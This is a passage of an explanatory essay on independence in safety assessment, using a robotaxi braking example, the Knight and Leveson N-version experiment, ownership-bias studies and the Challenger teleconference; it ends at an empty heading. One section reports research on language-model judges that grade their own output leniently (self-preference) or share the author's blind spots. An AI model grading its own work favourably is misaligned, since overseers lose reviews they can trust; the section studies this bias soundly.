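# Not grading one's own homework: independence in safety assessment

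## What a safety assessment is and what makes it independent

A safety assessment is an evidence-based judgment of whether a system is safe enough or meets its safety requirements. Nuclear operators, railways, armed forces and car makers use safety assessments to help decide whether a reactor may run or a vehicle may go on the road. Many of the rules they work under call for an independent assessor, meaning a person or body that did not make the system, is under no pressure from those who did, and has no stake in the result. Schools apply the same idea when they stop pupils from marking their own homework. This is harder in engineering, because the people who know a system best are usually the ones who built it, and somebody has to pay the assessor.

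Suppose a company is developing a robotaxi, a taxi that drives itself, and needs to know whether its emergency braking is good enough for city streets. The car has to notice a pedestrian who steps off the kerb and stop in time. The engineers write a requirement (stop short of a pedestrian at any speed up to 50 km/h), a hazard analysis of the ways braking could cause harm, the software, and reports of track tests. Each of these is a work product, which means any engineering output that somebody can review. The hazard analysis should list braking too late, and also the less obvious failure of braking hard for a plastic bag when a lorry is close behind.

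The safety case ties the other work products together. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) defines it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case for the safety of a system in a given use and environment. In *Independent Safety Assessment of Safety Arguments* (2005), the safety engineer Peter Froome set out the main claims of a typical safety case. It claims that "safe" has been correctly defined and captured in the requirements, that the system meets those requirements, that the people who build and run the system will keep it safe over its lifetime, and that the assumptions behind the whole argument hold. The robotaxi's assumptions need close scrutiny, because track tests with new tyres and clean sensors don't show that a taxi will be safe in its second winter, when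 its tyres are worn and its sensors are dirty.

The ministry uses "counter-evidence" to mean evidence that could refute a safety claim, such as the one test at dusk in which the car detected a wheelchair user late. An argument that omits it may read better but be weaker. The ministry also distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report, which summarises it. An assessor who reads only the report sees only what the makers chose to include.

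### Checking, auditing and assessing

Nearly everyone on such a project checks something, starting with the programmer who runs new code to see if it works. The US National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) distinguishes two aims of such checks. Verification is meant to show that a product matches its specification, and validation that it does its job in use. Suppose a specification requires braking software to recognise pedestrians taller than 1.2 metres. Software that does so every time passes verification but may still miss a four-year-old, a danger that validation ought to catch.

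ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), better known as ISO 26262, is the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems. It defines an audit as an examination of a process against its objectives, and an assessment as an examination of whether the item itself achieves the objectives of the standard. An auditor of the braking project would check whether the engineers reviewed every change and ran every test in the plan. The engineers could do all of this and still produce a car that does not stop. Froome therefore argued that auditing alone cannot show whether equipment is safe, because safety is a property of the equipment and only indirectly of the way people made it. The National Research Council committee also considered a review of the process insufficient on its own, but added that an exhaustive review of the product is impractical, so most real checks combine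 the two.

Assessment is also wider than verification. According to the ISA Working Group's *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (2011), guidance from a British group of safety engineers, the assessor judges whether the safety requirements are appropriate and adequate for the planned use, and whether the system satisfies them. The assessor of the robotaxi may therefore find fault with the 1.2 metre requirement itself. The assessor carries out audits, reads the project's documents and does extra analysis where that seems necessary, perhaps recalculating stopping distances on a wet road or watching a test at the track.

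Either a system's maker or an outsider can verify the system or assess its safety, but independence matters most where the check requires the most judgment. A track test requires little, because the car either stops short of the dummy or it doesn't. But honest engineers may disagree about whether five hundred such tests are enough for a city with snow, and a stake in the answer can bias them without their noticing.

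### Where the British assessor came from

In Britain the independent assessor's role grew out of nuclear power. The Central Electricity Generating Board, the state body that then ran the power stations of England and Wales, wanted to build a pressurised water reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk. In 1980 the government told Parliament that the board would have to submit a safety case to the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate when it applied for a licence, so the body judging the safety argument would be separate from the one that wrote it. Sir Frank Layfield held a public inquiry into the plan from January 1983 to March 1985, according to The National Archives' *Sizewell B Inquiry*. The board also had a Health and Safety Department that did its own scrutiny and dealt with the inspectorate. The department was separate from the operating side up to director level.

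Froome and a colleague, Robin Bloomfield, were in that department during the inquiry, and they drew on the experience when their firm, Adelard, wrote a safety standard for the Ministry of Defence. The ministry published it in 1991 as Interim Defence Standard 00-56. Military projects had no statutory regulator, so the drafters meant the new assessor to do part of a regulator's job as well as give an independent opinion. Late in the drafting, a steering committee changed the title from "independent safety assessor" to "independent safety auditor", and by Froome's account people have been confused about the job ever since. A contractor might refuse to hand over data on failure rates because analysing data is not auditing. Froome doesn't accept that excuse if the assessor thinks the safety argument needs the data.

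The drafters expected the contractor to appoint the assessor. At that time the ministry had Crown immunity, a legal protection for the state, and people saw safety as largely the contractor's responsibility. Under the 2023 edition, the ministry instead appoints the independent safety auditor, who must come from an independent organisation, and the contractor appoints a different auditor to check that the contractor is carrying out its own safety plan. In the arrangement Froome described in 2005, the project leader could overrule the assessor and kept full responsibility for safety. Froome was one of the drafters, so the paper is good evidence of what they intended, but it is less useful for judging how well the arrangement worked because it doesn't count faults found or accidents avoided.

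The older in-house model is also still used. The Safety Directors Forum's *Independent Oversight* (2025) describes good practice for British nuclear sites as having an oversight function outside the operational chain of command, with authority to look at anything and a way to raise concerns beyond its own managers.

### What independence consists of

Safety standards have mostly described independence as organisational separation: a different person, department or company does the assessment, with more separation for more dangerous systems. Froome thought it mattered more that assessors are protected from pressure to change their opinions, and that a thorough assessment will help their careers rather than harm them.

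In *Independence and Safety* (2025), the engineer Philip Koopman includes incentives in his definition of independence. He counts a safety review as independent if the reviewers are technically competent to do it and have "no substantive incentives to stating a particular outcome" beyond the duty to use sound professional judgment. This fits well enough with Froome's wish to see searching assessments rewarded, because a reward for thoroughness need not depend on the verdict. But every assessor has some interests, and the definition does not settle how strong an interest must be to count as "substantive". It is also much easier to find out who reports to whom than what somebody wants, which is a fair reason for standards to rely on the organization chart instead. Koopman objects that this assumes the company picks competent reviewers and puts no indirect influence on them.

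An assessor can lose independence in several separate ways. One is by assessing their own work, which compromises an assessment even without any bad motive. *Nuclear Safety Advice and Independent Challenge* (2023), from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, quotes the European nuclear rule that people who carry out independent assessments "shall not assess their own work". It also says an independent person should have had no earlier part in developing the ideas or decisions under review. Assessors can easily become authors by accident. Froome describes a classic problem in which a contractor asks the assessor to rewrite the weak passages of a safety case; an assessor who agrees has then written part of the argument. Giving advice has a similar effect, since advisers want their advice to succeed. The ISA Working Group's *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) therefore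 allows general advice, such as how to interpret a standard, but warns against recommending a particular design option. If the assessor tells the robotaxi company to add a second radar, next month's assessment will be partly of the assessor's own idea. Shared tools can also carry the makers' mistakes into the assessment. The National Research Council committee wanted checkers to have their own test tools where practicable and to test any shared ones separately. An assessor who replays the braking scenarios in the company's simulator will repeat any errors in how it models wet roads.

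Management pressure is any use of authority, pay, schedule or career prospects that makes one answer worse for the assessor than another. Koopman gives the example of a head of engineering who threatens to fire an assessor for withholding approval, but pressure can be much milder. ONR wants independent challenge to come from people with no line responsibility for the activity, because someone who has to deliver a braking system by June feels the deadline even if nobody threatens them.

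An assessor can have a personal stake in the outcome even without pressure from a manager. Koopman imagines an assessor who hasn't been told to say yes but holds a few million dollars in stock options that will be worthless if the launch is delayed. A close friendship with the engineer whose work is under review is another such stake. Moving the assessor to a different department would not remove either stake.

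Koopman includes competence in independence because experts can easily convince a reviewer who is free to object but lacks their expertise. A company that wants approval may choose such a reviewer, who then has to take the makers' word for things, so the makers are in effect assessing themselves. Koopman's example is a review board with strong skills in operations and system safety but only a shallow knowledge of machine learning, the technique by which software learns from examples. Such a board might check the robotaxi's brake hydraulics in detail but accept the pedestrian detector on trust. Froome's list of what assessors need includes technical knowledge, auditing skill, and the character to hold a position firmly without picking a fight, often while the project is running out of time and money. Few people have all of these qualities, which is one reason Froome preferred teams.

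### What sound judgment requires

Independence is meant to support sound technical judgment, which has other requirements too. The working group's code requires assessors to separate fact and evidence from opinion and judgment. "The car stopped in time in 498 of 500 runs" would be a fact about the robotaxi. "The two failures do not matter, because the service will not run at dusk" is a judgment, and readers should be able to recognize it as one. The code also asks assessors to focus their effort where the risk is, to weigh both direct evidence, such as test results, and indirect evidence about the process, and to keep an open mind about unfamiliar methods. For example, they should not treat an unusual way of testing brakes as a fault in the brakes.

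The findings should also include the assessor's doubts. The code warns equally against "good news only" and "bad news only" cultures, and it tells assessors to speak up if they lack the resources to do the work properly. If the people in charge reject a judgment, the assessor should make sure those responsible for safety know the consequences. Practitioners drew up these norms for themselves, and the code offers no evidence that assessors who adopt it judge better than others.

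The assessor must also be able to conclude that a system is inadequate, because otherwise approval is weak evidence that it is adequate. For example, the braking system might have an 80% chance of being adequate before anyone assesses it. If the assessor approves every adequate system and one in ten inadequate ones, approval raises that chance to about 98% (0.80 divided by 0.82). If pressure leads the assessor to approve nine in ten inadequate systems, approval raises the chance only to about 82%, so the company learns almost nothing, even though the report may look the same.

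### Which pressures remain

No single kind of separation removes every pressure on an assessor, so any arrangement should be judged by which pressures it removes and which it leaves. The National Research Council committee divided independence into technical, managerial and financial parts, and an assessor can have one without another. NASA's safety office at the Johnson Space Center had managerial independence because it reported to the centre's director and not to the Space Shuttle programme. But part of its money came from the programme, so it had no financial independence from the people whose work it checked.

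The committee found similar gaps in other arrangements. A separate company may do the checking, but the office that runs the development may still pay and direct it. Checkers inside the developer's company can report to different managers but still work under the same profit motive and with the same colleagues. Where they report to the development team's managers, the committee thought that any remaining independence came from their personal diligence and integrity. It rated checkers as fully independent only if they were an outside team reporting to a part of the customer's organisation with no role in the development.

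The robotaxi company also has to choose who assesses its braking software. An engineer from another department did not write the software but may hold the same stock options as the people who did. An outside firm would hold no options but would probably want the next contract. A government inspector doesn't need the contract but may never have seen the company's code.

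## Why authors miss faults in their own work

The engineers who wrote the robotaxi's braking software will be the first to check it. They will find many of its faults but miss some that an outsider would have seen. Ownership bias is the tendency to overlook faults in work one has made or helped to make, or to overvalue that work. It can affect even an honest engineer who is under no pressure to reach a particular answer.

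Authors miss faults in their own work for two reasons. One is that the author's check repeats the thinking that caused the fault. An engineer who assumes that pedestrians walk upright will write software for upright pedestrians and then test it on upright dummies. When rereading the code, the same engineer may see the line they meant to type instead of the one they typed. The other reason is attachment. People may value a thing more because they made it, or defend a decision because it was theirs, so an engineer who notices that the car reacts late to a crawling child may decide too easily that the case is rare. A reviewer with no attachment to the software would avoid the second problem but might still assume that pedestrians walk upright.

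### Reading what one meant to write

In two experiments published in 1993, students wrote an essay and later proofread it for errors such as "student like" for "student life". When they proofread 20 minutes after writing, they found fewer errors in their own essays than in other students' essays that they had never seen. But familiarity also helped, as students found more errors in someone else's essay if they had first read a clean copy. Results from the second experiment, which left two weeks between writing and proofreading, suggested that authors do worse because they are extremely familiar with the text, and that having written it has no further effect.

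Knowing what a text should say helps readers find its faults, up to a point. Beyond that, they presumably rely on memory and stop looking closely at the page. If this holds for engineering documents, an engineer who sets a hazard analysis aside for a few weeks should find more of its faults afterwards, and a colleague who attended every design meeting may miss about as many as its author.

The experiments apply best to slips, such as a wrong number in a table or a missing "not". The worst fault in a hazard analysis is often a hazard that nobody wrote down. The text then contains no visible error, so a reader has to think of the hazard independently to notice that it is missing. For such omissions, it matters more whether two people who think about the same problem separately will make the same mistakes.

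### Separate authors, shared mistakes

Software engineers had a practical reason to ask whether people working separately make the same mistakes. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system acts on the majority's answer. If each version fails once in a thousand cases and the failures are unrelated, any two versions will fail together about once in a million cases. The Airbus A310 airliner used a two-program variant to control its slats and flaps, and the controls disconnected if the programs disagreed by too much.

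Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1984 and reported the results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss them with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a trusted program that had already been through several million tests.

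Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been unrelated, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 127 cases in which two or more failed. The difference is 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

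Programs from both universities failed in the same cases, so the shared failures cannot be explained only by students at one university picking up each other's habits. One Virginia program failed in 323 cases, and a particular Irvine program failed in all of them too. By chance, we would expect less than one joint failure for that pair.

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. In one case, a programmer working with the coordinates of three points mistyped `y[j]` as `y[i]` for the second point, which made the program fail 1,297 times. An author rereading that line could easily see the letter they meant to type, while a second reader would have a fair chance of catching the error. Another fault was a gap in reasoning. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they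 form is zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. A second reader with the same gap would approve the code. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. Some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and when they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were very similar.

They also asked the students how reliable their own programs were. Of the 21 who gave a figure, 15 said 98% or lower, though even the least reliable program did better than that. These students underestimated their programs and had still left faults in them. Suspecting that a program has a fault somewhere does not help much in finding a specific one, such as the forgotten 180 degrees.

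Advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. The experiment did have limits. Most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees, and the longest program had about a thousand lines. But even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued more broadly that, at the extremely low failure rates life-critical software needs, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written versions fail independently.

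The students wrote programs but did not review them, so applying the experiment to safety assessment requires assuming that someone who would have made a mistake will also fail to notice it in another person's work. This seems likely, but the experiment did not test it.

### How much a second reader adds

Suppose the robotaxi's hazard analysis contains 100 faults, and that the author and a reviewer each miss 30% of them. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss a given fault is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so nine faults survive. If their misses are related, let r be the correlation between them, which is 0 when one person's misses tell us nothing about the other's and 1 when both miss exactly the same faults. The chance that both miss a fault is then

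0.3 × 0.3 + r × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.09 + 0.21r.

The 0.21 is the variance of an event that happens 30% of the time. Multiplying it by r gives the covariance, which is how far the rate of joint misses exceeds the rate expected by chance.

| Correlation r | Faults that both miss | Author's misses that the reviewer catches | Reviewer's chance of catching a fault the author missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 21 | 70% |
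| 0.5 | about 20 | about 10 | 35% |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 0% |

The reviewer is equally good in all three rows. A manager who tested each reviewer on the original document would count 70 faults found every time, and could not tell that one reviewer had added nothing to the author's own check.

Some correlation between the faults two readers miss is hard to avoid, even if the readers are strangers, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose half the faults are easy to see and each reader misses 10% of them, while half are hard and each reader misses 50%. Each reader then misses 30% overall. If the two work separately, they will both miss 13 faults out of 100 on average, rather than the nine expected if all faults were equally hard to see. This is a correlation of about 0.19. The correlation is higher if the two are an author and a teammate, because they have probably read the same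 specification, learned from the same past failures and used the same simulator. They may also have agreed on the same assumptions, such as that nobody crawls across a main road.

A reviewer's independence from the author can matter more than skill. If the author has missed 30 of a document's 100 faults, a colleague who misses 30% of faults, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the author's, leaves about 20 in the document. An outsider who misses half of all faults, but whose misses are unrelated to the author's, leaves 15.

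These numbers are illustrations, and the correlation r will differ between teams and between kinds of fault. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, r works out to about 0.59 for the pair of programs with 323 shared failures, but it was close to zero for most pairs from the two universities. A company could estimate its own r by planting known faults in a copy of an old hazard analysis and recording which ones each reader misses.

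### Valuing the work and defending the decision

The evidence on attachment comes mostly from psychologists who study consumers and investors. In *The IKEA Effect*, Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) asked some of 52 participants to assemble a plain storage box and gave the others an identical box already assembled. Everyone could then bid their own money for the box, under rules that made it sensible to bid what it was worth to them. The builders bid 78 cents on average and the others 48 cents. In a second experiment, people who folded paper frogs and cranes bid 23 cents for their own, while other people bid 5 cents for the same objects and 27 cents for ones made by experts.

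The folders did not seem to know that they were overvaluing their frogs. In a small follow-up, 14 students bid an average of 19 cents for cranes they had folded, and guessed that the average student would bid 21 cents. This is the most troubling of the results for safety work, because an author who knew that their opinion was inflated could allow for it.

The effect depended on finishing the job. People who built a small Lego set bid twice as much for it as for their partner's set, but the difference was not statistically significant among people who built a set and then took it apart. Authors may therefore be more receptive to criticism before they finish a safety case, although these experiments did not involve criticism.

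*The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) supports the original result and attributes it to psychological ownership, the feeling that a thing is one's own. If that is right, a manager who wrote none of the braking software but thinks of it as "my system" may overvalue it too. Studies of mere ownership, where people own a thing they did not make, also suggest this, but with a little less certainty. FORRT's *Beyond mere ownership*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one 2020 replication of an older experiment. The researchers who ran it considered it a success, but the atlas records the outcome as mixed.

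The experiments with paper frogs were very different from assessing a reactor, because the sums were under a dollar and nobody was looking for faults. They give us reason to expect that authors will overrate a finished safety case as a whole, but they don't show whether an author will miss a particular hazard. People also don't always overrate their own work. The programmers at Virginia and Irvine were modest about theirs, perhaps partly because they knew somebody was about to test their programs.

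The evidence that people defend decisions because they made them is weaker. In a classic experiment that the organisational psychologist Barry Staw published in 1976, participants played an executive who had to put a company's development money into one of two product lines. They then learned how both lines had done over the next five years, and divided a further $20 million between them. Other participants inherited the first choice from somebody else. Staw reported that people gave the most money to a failing product line when they had chosen it themselves, a pattern known as escalation of commitment.

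Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, repeated Staw's experiment with 365 Polish speakers, one and a half times as many participants as Staw had, and did not find the same effect. Their participants gave more money to products that had done well, but it made no detectable difference who had chosen first. Staw had also asked the people who made the first choice to write a short justification of it. Białek and colleagues sensibly left this step out, because writing a justification also improves memory, which makes the result harder to interpret. But safety engineers write and sign justifications as part of their job, so the failed replication is weaker evidence about them than about people who only picked an option.

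Other attempts have had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), whose analysis plan was registered in advance, found partial support for Staw. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* lists two replications, the failed one by Białek and colleagues and a 2022 study with a mixed outcome. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested the common remedy of giving later decisions about a project to someone who did not make the first one, and found conditional support for it in a working organisation. This evidence makes the remedy a reasonable precaution when a braking design runs into trouble, but it is too weak to predict what any particular engineer will do.

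People may also stick to a failing course because others think better of them for it. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) ran three experiments with 3,888 participants and found that people place more trust in decision makers who escalate their commitment. An engineer who has lost faith in a sensor may therefore risk losing others' trust by admitting it, even if the engineer has no attachment to the sensor.

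### Language models that grade their own output

Developers now use language models to write documents and code, and also to grade them. A model that grades is called a judge. A judge may grade its own output more leniently than it should, a tendency researchers call self-preference.

In a 2024 study of summaries with three models, Panickssery and colleagues linked self-preference to self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own output from that of others. Wataoka and colleagues found the same year that judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. A model can usually predict its own text easily, so by this explanation a judge favours its own work because it is familiar.

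A model may give its own answers high marks because they are good, which makes self-preference hard to measure. Researchers have several ways to distinguish self-preference from deserved high marks.

One way to measure self-preference is to have different judges rank the same answer. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, takes the average rank that outside judges give an answer and subtracts the rank given by the model that wrote it. If outside judges place an answer third on average and the model that wrote it places it first, the difference is +2. An excellent answer that every judge ranks first scores zero, so the measure doesn't count quality as self-preference. A poor answer can still show self-preference if the model that wrote it ranks it higher than the other judges do.

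Another way to measure self-preference is to compare judges with human graders. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) measures how much more often a judge prefers a related model's answers than humans do, then subtracts the same excess for six unrelated judges. Suppose humans prefer a model's answers 50% of the time, a related judge 60% and the unrelated judges 56%. The related judge's excess is 10 points, but the unrelated judges share 6 of those, which leaves 4 points of self-preference. The measured self-preference was positive for most pairs of judge and related model.

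Researchers can also use tasks with a checkable answer, but a model that could not solve a problem often cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, whoever wrote them. If researchers count only the cases in which it votes for its own wrong answer, confusion will look like favouritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists* (2026) reproduced four well-known self-preference papers with a correction for this, and found that the judges' uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured effect on average. Half of the experiments lost statistical significance, though some evidence of bias remained.

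With better controls, the effect is smaller and less uniform than the first reports suggested. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down, and three showed no measurable bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own output most, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own down most. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark with judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, found large differences in the raw scores, but most of them disappeared after a correction for quality, and the rest came mainly from the Google judge. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) surveys the work since 2024 and describes the effect as "real but small", varying between models and due largely to style.

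The usual remedies help only in part. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges showed self-preference even when they graded against a detailed checklist. The bias was especially strong on programming tasks when the judge recognised its own output, and familiarity did not explain all of it. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) replaced a few words with synonyms to make it harder for judges to recognise their own answers, and self-preference fell. It returned when they removed most of the differences in style. They suggest that a judge may recognise its own output at many levels of meaning, some of which rewording does not change.

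A company that has one model write the robotaxi's hazard analysis and then review it can't assume in advance whether the review will be lenient, because this differs from model to model. It would have to measure the model's bias on similar work. Hazard analyses are open-ended prose, and *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* found significant bias in more models on text generation than on any other type of task.

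But shared blind spots are probably a bigger problem than leniency. A model that never lists crawling children as a hazard, and approves every hazard analysis that leaves them out, has zero self-preference, because it treats its own work and other people's alike. Yet when it reviews its own analysis, it misses this hazard again, as in the bottom row of the table above. Studies of self-preference don't measure this, so a company that relied on them alone could pick a fair judge with the same blind spots as the author.

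Using a different company's model as the reviewer would address a model's leniency towards its own output, though judges sometimes favour models related to them. It may do less about blind spots that models share. The correction in *M-GATE* can detect only biases that differ between its three judges, so it would miss a fault that all three overlook. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* found that models like model-written text in general, with no detectable extra liking for their own, and a change of judge would leave that bias in place. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to generate many versions of a program from a single specification, now that code takes little effort to produce. As with the 27 student programs in the 1980s, the question is whether the versions fail separately, and people should test this before they count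 them as separate.

### Why the author still has to check

An engineer may object that nobody knows the braking software as well as the people who wrote it. They know which part they wrote in a hurry, which test passes only on the second try, and why a certain limit is 0.4 seconds and not 0.5. An outsider may take weeks to learn this, and may never learn some of it. The proofreading experiments give the objection some support, since students found more errors in an essay when they already knew what it should say.

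Authors find some kinds of fault more reliably than outsiders do. Suppose a hazard analysis contains 100 faults, of which 60 are errors of detail and 40 come from mistaken assumptions. The author knows the details and misses only 10% of the errors of detail, but shares the mistaken assumptions and misses 80% of the faults that come from them. An outsider misses 50% of the errors of detail and 30% of the faults that come from mistaken assumptions.

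| Who checks | Errors of detail left (of 60) | Mistaken assumptions left (of 40) | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author only | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| Outsider only | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Both | 3 | about 10 | about 13 |

The author alone does slightly better than the outsider alone, so a company that could choose only one might reasonably choose the author. Together they miss about 13 faults, fewer than the 16 expected if their misses were unrelated overall (0.38 × 0.42 = 0.16). Their misses are slightly negatively correlated because each is good at finding the kinds of faults the other often misses. The estimate of 13 assumes that both check as carefully as they would alone, and that neither leaves the hard parts to the other.

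An author who checks the work again, perhaps with more time and a better checklist, will catch some of the six errors of detail but miss most of the 32 mistaken assumptions, because those don't look like mistakes to the author. The author's check is therefore necessary but can't be the last one.

Once the outsider has reported, the author still has to respond to the findings. Some will be wrong because the outsider has misunderstood the design, and the author is best placed to explain why. But the author will also be tempted to explain away findings that are right. If the outsider says the car may not stop for a crawling child and the author replies that children never crawl on main roads, someone other than the author should decide whether that answer is good enough.

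## How management pressure reaches an assessor

An assessor usually has a manager, and the manager may need the assessor to approve the work. Koopman gives an extreme example in which a head of engineering threatens to fire an assessor for refusing to approve a robotaxi. The head of engineering is the assessor's direct boss and will get a huge bonus if the sign-off comes on time. The boss also promises to hire someone else who will sign, and to make sure the assessor never works in the industry again. The assessor may also have health problems or a family to support. Koopman adds that in real life a small part of this pressure would probably be enough to corrupt the assessment.

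The fear that accidents will expose an unsafe car may not be enough to make the head of engineering careful. Koopman argues that everyone further up is under the same pressure to launch, including a chief executive whom the board will dismiss if a late launch costs the company its next round of funding. If the car is fairly safe but not safe enough, the big accident may well come after the managers have collected their bonuses and sold their shares.

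### The channels of pressure

The reporting line puts pressure on an assessor even if nobody makes a threat. An assessor who reports to the head of engineering has to take bad news to the person it hurts most, and that person also assigns the assessor's work and writes the yearly appraisal. Dismissal is the most severe use of the same authority, but a company doesn't need to use it often, because assessors who see a colleague leave suddenly after refusing to sign will take it as a warning.

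Pay and shares can put pressure on an assessor even if no manager says anything. If the whole department gets a bonus for releasing the car by June, an assessor who finds a serious fault in May loses money, and so do the colleagues at the next desk.

A tight schedule makes it harder for an assessor to refuse approval, because everyone can see who caused the delay. Goodin's *A Silent Safety Program* quotes the investigators of the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, who found that nobody at NASA wanted to be the one to say a date was impossible. A tight schedule also leaves less time to look for faults. An assessor who gets two days for a two-week review will find fewer of them, and may then believe the car is safer than it is.

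Managers who choose the reviewers may not need to pressure anyone. They can pick someone who rarely objects or doesn't understand machine learning, or they can give a good assessor too little help.

The last channel is the burden of proof. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 30% chance that the robotaxi is unsafe. If the engineers have to show with 95% confidence that it is safe, the car stays off the road, but with the same evidence it goes out if the assessor has to show with 95% confidence that it is unsafe. For any probability between 5% and 95%, the result depends entirely on who has to prove what.

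### A model of the decision to sign

A simple model shows how much the cost of refusing can matter. Let p be the probability, in the assessor's own judgment, that the system is unsafe. Let q be the chance that, if it is unsafe, an accident follows and the assessor is held to account for it. L is what the assessor then loses, and k is the cost of refusing to sign. An assessor who weighs only personal cost signs when

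p × q × L < k.

The left side is the expected loss from signing. Suppose q is 0.1 and L is 100, so an assessor who signs for a system that is certainly unsafe loses 10 on average. If the loss from refusing is 1, perhaps an unpleasant week at work, the assessor refuses once p passes 10%. If it is 5, perhaps a missed promotion, the threshold rises to 50%. If it is more than 10, the assessor signs regardless of the evidence. The same assessor, with the same skill and test results, would therefore reject a robotaxi with a 30% chance of being unsafe at one company and approve it at another.

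Threats, bonuses and schedule pressure all raise k. Schedule pressure can also lower the assessor's estimate of p by leaving less time for the review. A manager who picks the reviewer can pick someone with a low p or a high k from the start.

A company could also try to raise q, for example by keeping a signed record of who approved what. If q rises from 0.1 to 0.5, an assessor who loses 5 by refusing goes back to refusing at 10%. But an assessor who loses only 1 by refusing would now refuse at 2%. Fear of blame, like fear of the boss, can distort judgment, and here it might keep a good system off the road.

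The model's most important omission is conscience. It counts the passengers' deaths only if somebody punishes the assessor for them, but most people would care about the deaths anyway. We can add a term c for the guilt the assessor feels after signing for a system that turns out to be unsafe, whether or not anyone else finds out. The assessor then signs when p × (q × L + c) < k. If c is 40 and k, what the assessor loses by refusing, is 5, the assessor again refuses once p reaches 10%. A strong conscience can therefore offset a good deal of pressure, but only if the assessor estimates p honestly. Someone who badly needs the job may come to believe that p is 5%, and can then sign without guilt.

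The model also assumes that refusing to sign stops the release. If the head of engineering will find someone else to sign, refusing may seem pointless as well as harmful to the assessor. And it assumes the assessor decides alone, while real decisions often happen in meetings, where people can change each other's minds about what they have to prove.

### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Their managers reversed the advice before midnight. The shuttle broke up soon after launch, and its crew of seven died. The presidential commission on the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, took testimony from most of the people involved, so we know in unusual detail how the advice changed.

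The engineers worried about the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between the booster's segments. Cold makes rubber stiff, and engineer Roger Boisjoly compared sealing the joint with a cold O-ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, the seals had been at 53°F (12°C), and the engineers had afterwards found jet-black grease behind the first seal, a sign that hot gas had got past it.

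Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had heard about the forecast that afternoon and told a colleague in Utah that this should be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision". The main teleconference began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Thiokol's plant in Utah, the launch site in Florida, and the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, presented the recommendation not to launch with the seals below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, said he couldn't recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

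George Hardy, a NASA manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's advice but would not recommend launching over its objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, thought the data did not change the reasons for accepting the joint as it was. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the old ones, and that the new rule might ground the shuttle until April.

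Some of NASA's technical questions were fair. When somebody asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't and had been trying to get the data since October. Somebody else pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the damage had been much worse on the cold launch, but he was comparing only a couple of flights. An honest assessor could have been unsure how the cold would affect the seals.

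Kilminster then asked for five minutes to talk with his colleagues in private, and they took about thirty. By Boisjoly's account, Jerry Mason, the most senior manager in the room, began by saying they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went through their case again. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw nobody was listening. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund and Kilminster, made the final decision without the engineers. Boisjoly testified no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster told NASA that Thiokol now recommended the launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

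#### How the question was turned round

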